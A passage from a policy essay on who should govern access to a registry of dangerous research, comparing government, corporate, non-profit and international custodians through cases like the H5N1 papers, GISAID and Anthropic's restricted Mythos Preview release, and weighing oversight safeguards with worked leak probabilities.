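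These conditions suit a registry surprisingly well, because evidence of misconduct can usually be separated from the dangerous detail, which is often impossible with a secret military operation. A reader who published the wheat disease's mechanism would almost certainly fail the public safety condition, but one who revealed that the custodian had shown the entry to a weapons laboratory could meet all five conditions without describing the disease.

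Sagar's critics disagree about how much can be fixed. In *Live and Let Leak*, Shafer (2014) argues that Sagar overestimates the damage leaks do and underestimates how hard they are to stop. The first point offers little reassurance when a leak could reveal a method of mass killing, but the second applies fully. Aftergood thinks Sagar gives up too early on reform from inside, and cites the interagency appeals panel that has released more text in about seven in ten cases. Its members worked for the executive branch, so officials can correct other officials if their job is to review secrets rather than create them.

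### A government and its advisers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advised on the H5N1 papers, is the closest the United States has come to a standing panel on who should read dangerous biology research. It includes scientists, lawyers and security specialists, but it can only advise. In 2005 the board unanimously supported publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus in *Science*. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published it even if the board had voted against publication.

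The board's independence is also doubtful. Under American law, the agency that oversees an advisory committee chooses its members, and the government can dismiss them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) oversees this board and also funds much of the research in question. Evans and colleagues point out that the NIH can therefore shape the panel that advises on its own projects. In 2014 it dismissed the remaining original members just as concern was growing about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Replacing members after nine years could be ordinary turnover, but an outsider cannot tell that from the removal of critics.

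After the board reversed its advice on the H5N1 papers in 2012, one of its members, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce that result. The letter soon reached journalists. Whether or not he was right, he had no independent body to take the complaint to.

Evans and colleagues do not think scientists should decide alone either. Researchers need publications for their careers, and they often cannot see the classified evidence about who might misuse a result. Regulators are biased toward restriction, for much the same reasons as self-protective graders. The paper proposes separating powers by giving decisions to a body that neither funds the research nor answers to politicians worried about the next election.

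### A company's access list

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos Preview model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to AlterNet, which summarised an Axios story, the company gave more than 40 companies and organisations access to test it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services, was not among them. Anthropic had briefed CISA, but the Commerce Department and the NSA were the agencies testing the model. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

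The list was short for a sensible reason. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that leading AI companies wanted trusted organisations to improve their defences before attackers had similar models. It also notes that almost all the relevant technical experts work in the private sector. If a large software maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who have never heard of the list.

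But some people depend on help that a software maker will not give them. CSIS names local water systems, electric utilities, small businesses and volunteers who maintain free software as especially vulnerable. CISA would normally help many of them, so leaving it out mattered more than leaving out another bank. It is unclear why Anthropic did so. Axios suggested that turmoil at CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, may have discouraged Anthropic from including the agency. CISA had also lost a third of its staff.

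The larger problem is that nobody outside Anthropic had a right to an explanation. A company can ordinarily choose its customers, but that is a poor justification when the choice affects whose water supply is safe. A company acting as the registry's custodian would also know which readers were its customers and which were its competitors. It could lessen suspicion of favoritism by publishing its criteria and letting an outside body hear complaints from anyone it refused.

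### A non-profit database

GISAID, a database of virus genomes, was launched in 2008, when many governments were reluctant to share bird flu data openly. Users have to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and try to collaborate with them, and they may not pass the data on. These terms reassured scientists who feared that richer laboratories would publish their findings before they could. During the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories around the world deposited more than 15 million genomes there.

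In early 2021 hundreds of scientists called for coronavirus genomes to go into fully open databases, because GISAID's restrictions made large analyses harder. Others, particularly in poorer countries, defended the restrictions as their only protection.

A worse dispute followed in March 2023, when an international group noticed that Chinese researchers had uploaded genetic data from the Wuhan market linked to many early Covid-19 cases. Some samples containing the virus also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. The data disappeared from view after the group contacted the Chinese team. When the group published its analysis, GISAID temporarily suspended the group's access, saying it had broken the terms. The group denied this and said it had offered to collaborate.

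GISAID had written the rule, judged the breach and imposed the penalty during an argument about how a pandemic began. The OPCW's director-general had a similar combination of roles during the Douma leaks. *Science* reported that year that researchers and funders struggled to find out how GISAID was run and who made its decisions. GISAID had won contributors' trust partly because it was neither a government nor a business, but that did not make it accountable to them.

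### What contributors are owed

Countries that supply samples have a stronger complaint than most outsiders, because without them there might be nothing to restrict. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days dozens of countries restricted flights from the region. That response may make the next government that finds something alarming less willing to report it.

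The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried to make sharing fairer. Under a 2011 framework for pandemic influenza, manufacturers that receive samples through its network promise something in return, such as a share of their vaccines in a pandemic. The 2025 Pandemic Agreement extends the idea to other diseases. It aims for 20% of participating manufacturers' production, at least half of it donated, but leaves the detailed terms to a separate annex. Genetic data weaken this arrangement, because a company that can download a sequence may not need the sample.

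The same claim would be harder to meet in a registry. If 40 countries contributed to one compartment and each added its own reader, the compartment would grow from 15 readers to 55. At the invented leak rate, the chance of a leak within ten years would rise from 14% to 42%. If the countries instead chose one reader for each of five world regions, the chance would rise only to 18%.

Most contributing countries would gain more from seeds, vaccines and early warnings than from the mechanism, so the custodian should promise those in writing. But a country with that promise still would not know whether a rival was quietly studying its weaknesses. The five regional readers would be there mainly to check that.

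### Comparing the deciders

| Who decides | Best claim to decide | Likely bias | Who can correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government | Its citizens can vote it out | Fear of blame, and interest in its own research or weapons | Courts, legislators and voters, if they find out |
| A company | It may understand the technology best and can act quickly | Customers, competitors and reputation | Its owners and regulators |
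| A non-profit or scientific committee | Expertise without sales or elections | Funders, contributors and colleagues | A board, which may have chosen its own members |
| An international body | It represents more of the people at risk | Deals between members | Member states, which may block one another |

None of the four has both the knowledge to make every decision and a good claim to make it for everyone, so it would be better to divide the work. An international body, or a group of legislatures, could approve the rules and the budget. A scientific committee could apply the rules to each entry and applicant, as the IBBIS committee does for one study, and an inspector appointed by neither could check the results. This would be slower than using a single custodian, so the rules would need a short procedure for emergencies.

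An international body also has to overcome disagreements among its members. The OPCW and the IAEA show that rival governments can accept a common custodian, but each is based on a treaty that took years to negotiate. A registry could start with a few willing countries, as long as its rules let others join and recognized some obligations to non-members.

### The case for a small circle of experts

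A plant disease specialist will judge the wheat entry better than a legislator or a farmers' representative. Experts can decide in an afternoon, and they know what the literature already reveals. Each overseer also adds another person who could leak. Suppose ten overseers can read all 200 entries and are as likely to leak as ordinary readers. If each leak exposes everything the leaker can open, the overseers would leak an average of 20 entries in ten years, on top of the 30 that the 150 ordinary readers would leak. Farmers might sensibly prefer fewer overseers.

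This is a good argument against letting overseers read everything, but most of their work does not require it. They can examine access logs, dates of reviews and reasons for refusals without opening a mechanism field. If each overseer could open only ten entries, the average number of entries leaked by all ten overseers together would fall from 20 to one.

Expertise also covers only part of the decision. A plant pathologist can estimate the chance that an attacker would succeed with the wheat disease, but has no special knowledge of how much danger Ethiopian farmers should accept so that Canadian breeders can work faster. That is a judgement about how to weigh each group's losses, and people who share a profession and a funder may all make the same judgement without noticing. Experts should probably have the final word on what an entry would enable someone to do, but not on how much risk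 others must bear.

### What each safeguard can detect

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published counts of entries, closed fields and readers | Secrecy that is spreading | False figures |
| Public admission criteria | Refusals that break the rules | Rules that are unfair to begin with |
| Appeals | Wrong refusals and needless restrictions | Mistakes that nobody knows about |
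| Cleared legislators | Policies that voters would reject | Most technical errors |
| Independent inspector | False figures, improper access and late reviews | What readers do with what they remember |
| Seats for those most exposed | Warnings that do not reach the people in danger | Anything the other members keep from them |
| Protected channels for dissent | Misconduct that the records conceal | Misconduct that everyone inside approves of |

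The published counts are the easiest safeguard to provide, and they let outsiders punish excessive secrecy even when they can't see the abuses it hides. Posner argues that one of Sagar's proposals relies on a similar assumption, that voters can punish a president for claiming too much secrecy. He thinks voters have little basis for judging how much is too much. Published counts would give outsiders some basis for that judgment, provided somebody checks them. An inspector should be able to compare the published list with the files and search for compartments that are not on it.

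An inspector can often detect improper access without checking every entry. If the custodian had let the wrong people open ten of the 200 entries, an inspector who checked the access records of 30 entries at random would have an 81% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If only one entry was affected, the chance would be 15%. Random checks are therefore good at detecting repeated breaches but are likely to miss a single one. The custodian should not know in advance which entries the inspector will choose.

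Cleared legislators need a power they can use without speaking publicly, such as a private vote to block new closed fields or order an inspection. Without that kind of power, a briefing can do harm, because the custodian can later say the legislators knew. Their committee should include members of opposing parties because, as Pozen notes, each party has a reason to expose the other's misconduct.

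People most exposed to a hazard also need more than a seat on the panel. A farmers' representative who is always outvoted makes the panel look respectable and gets little in return. The representative should be able to demand a written answer and refer a disputed decision to the inspector. Nobody can represent every farmer, and the custodian should not choose the representative, because it would be tempted to pick someone agreeable.

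Some misconduct will come to light only if a reader reports it. American officials can complain to their superiors and sometimes to Congress, but Posner notes that they can do nothing if both ignore them. A registry should let readers go straight to the inspector, who would have to reply by a deadline and could protect the readers' jobs. Suppose each of a compartment's 15 readers has a 5% chance of reporting serious misconduct without such protection and a 20% chance with it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it rises from 54% to 96%. That chance could be far lower, with or without protection, if all 15 work for the same agency and hope for promotion there.
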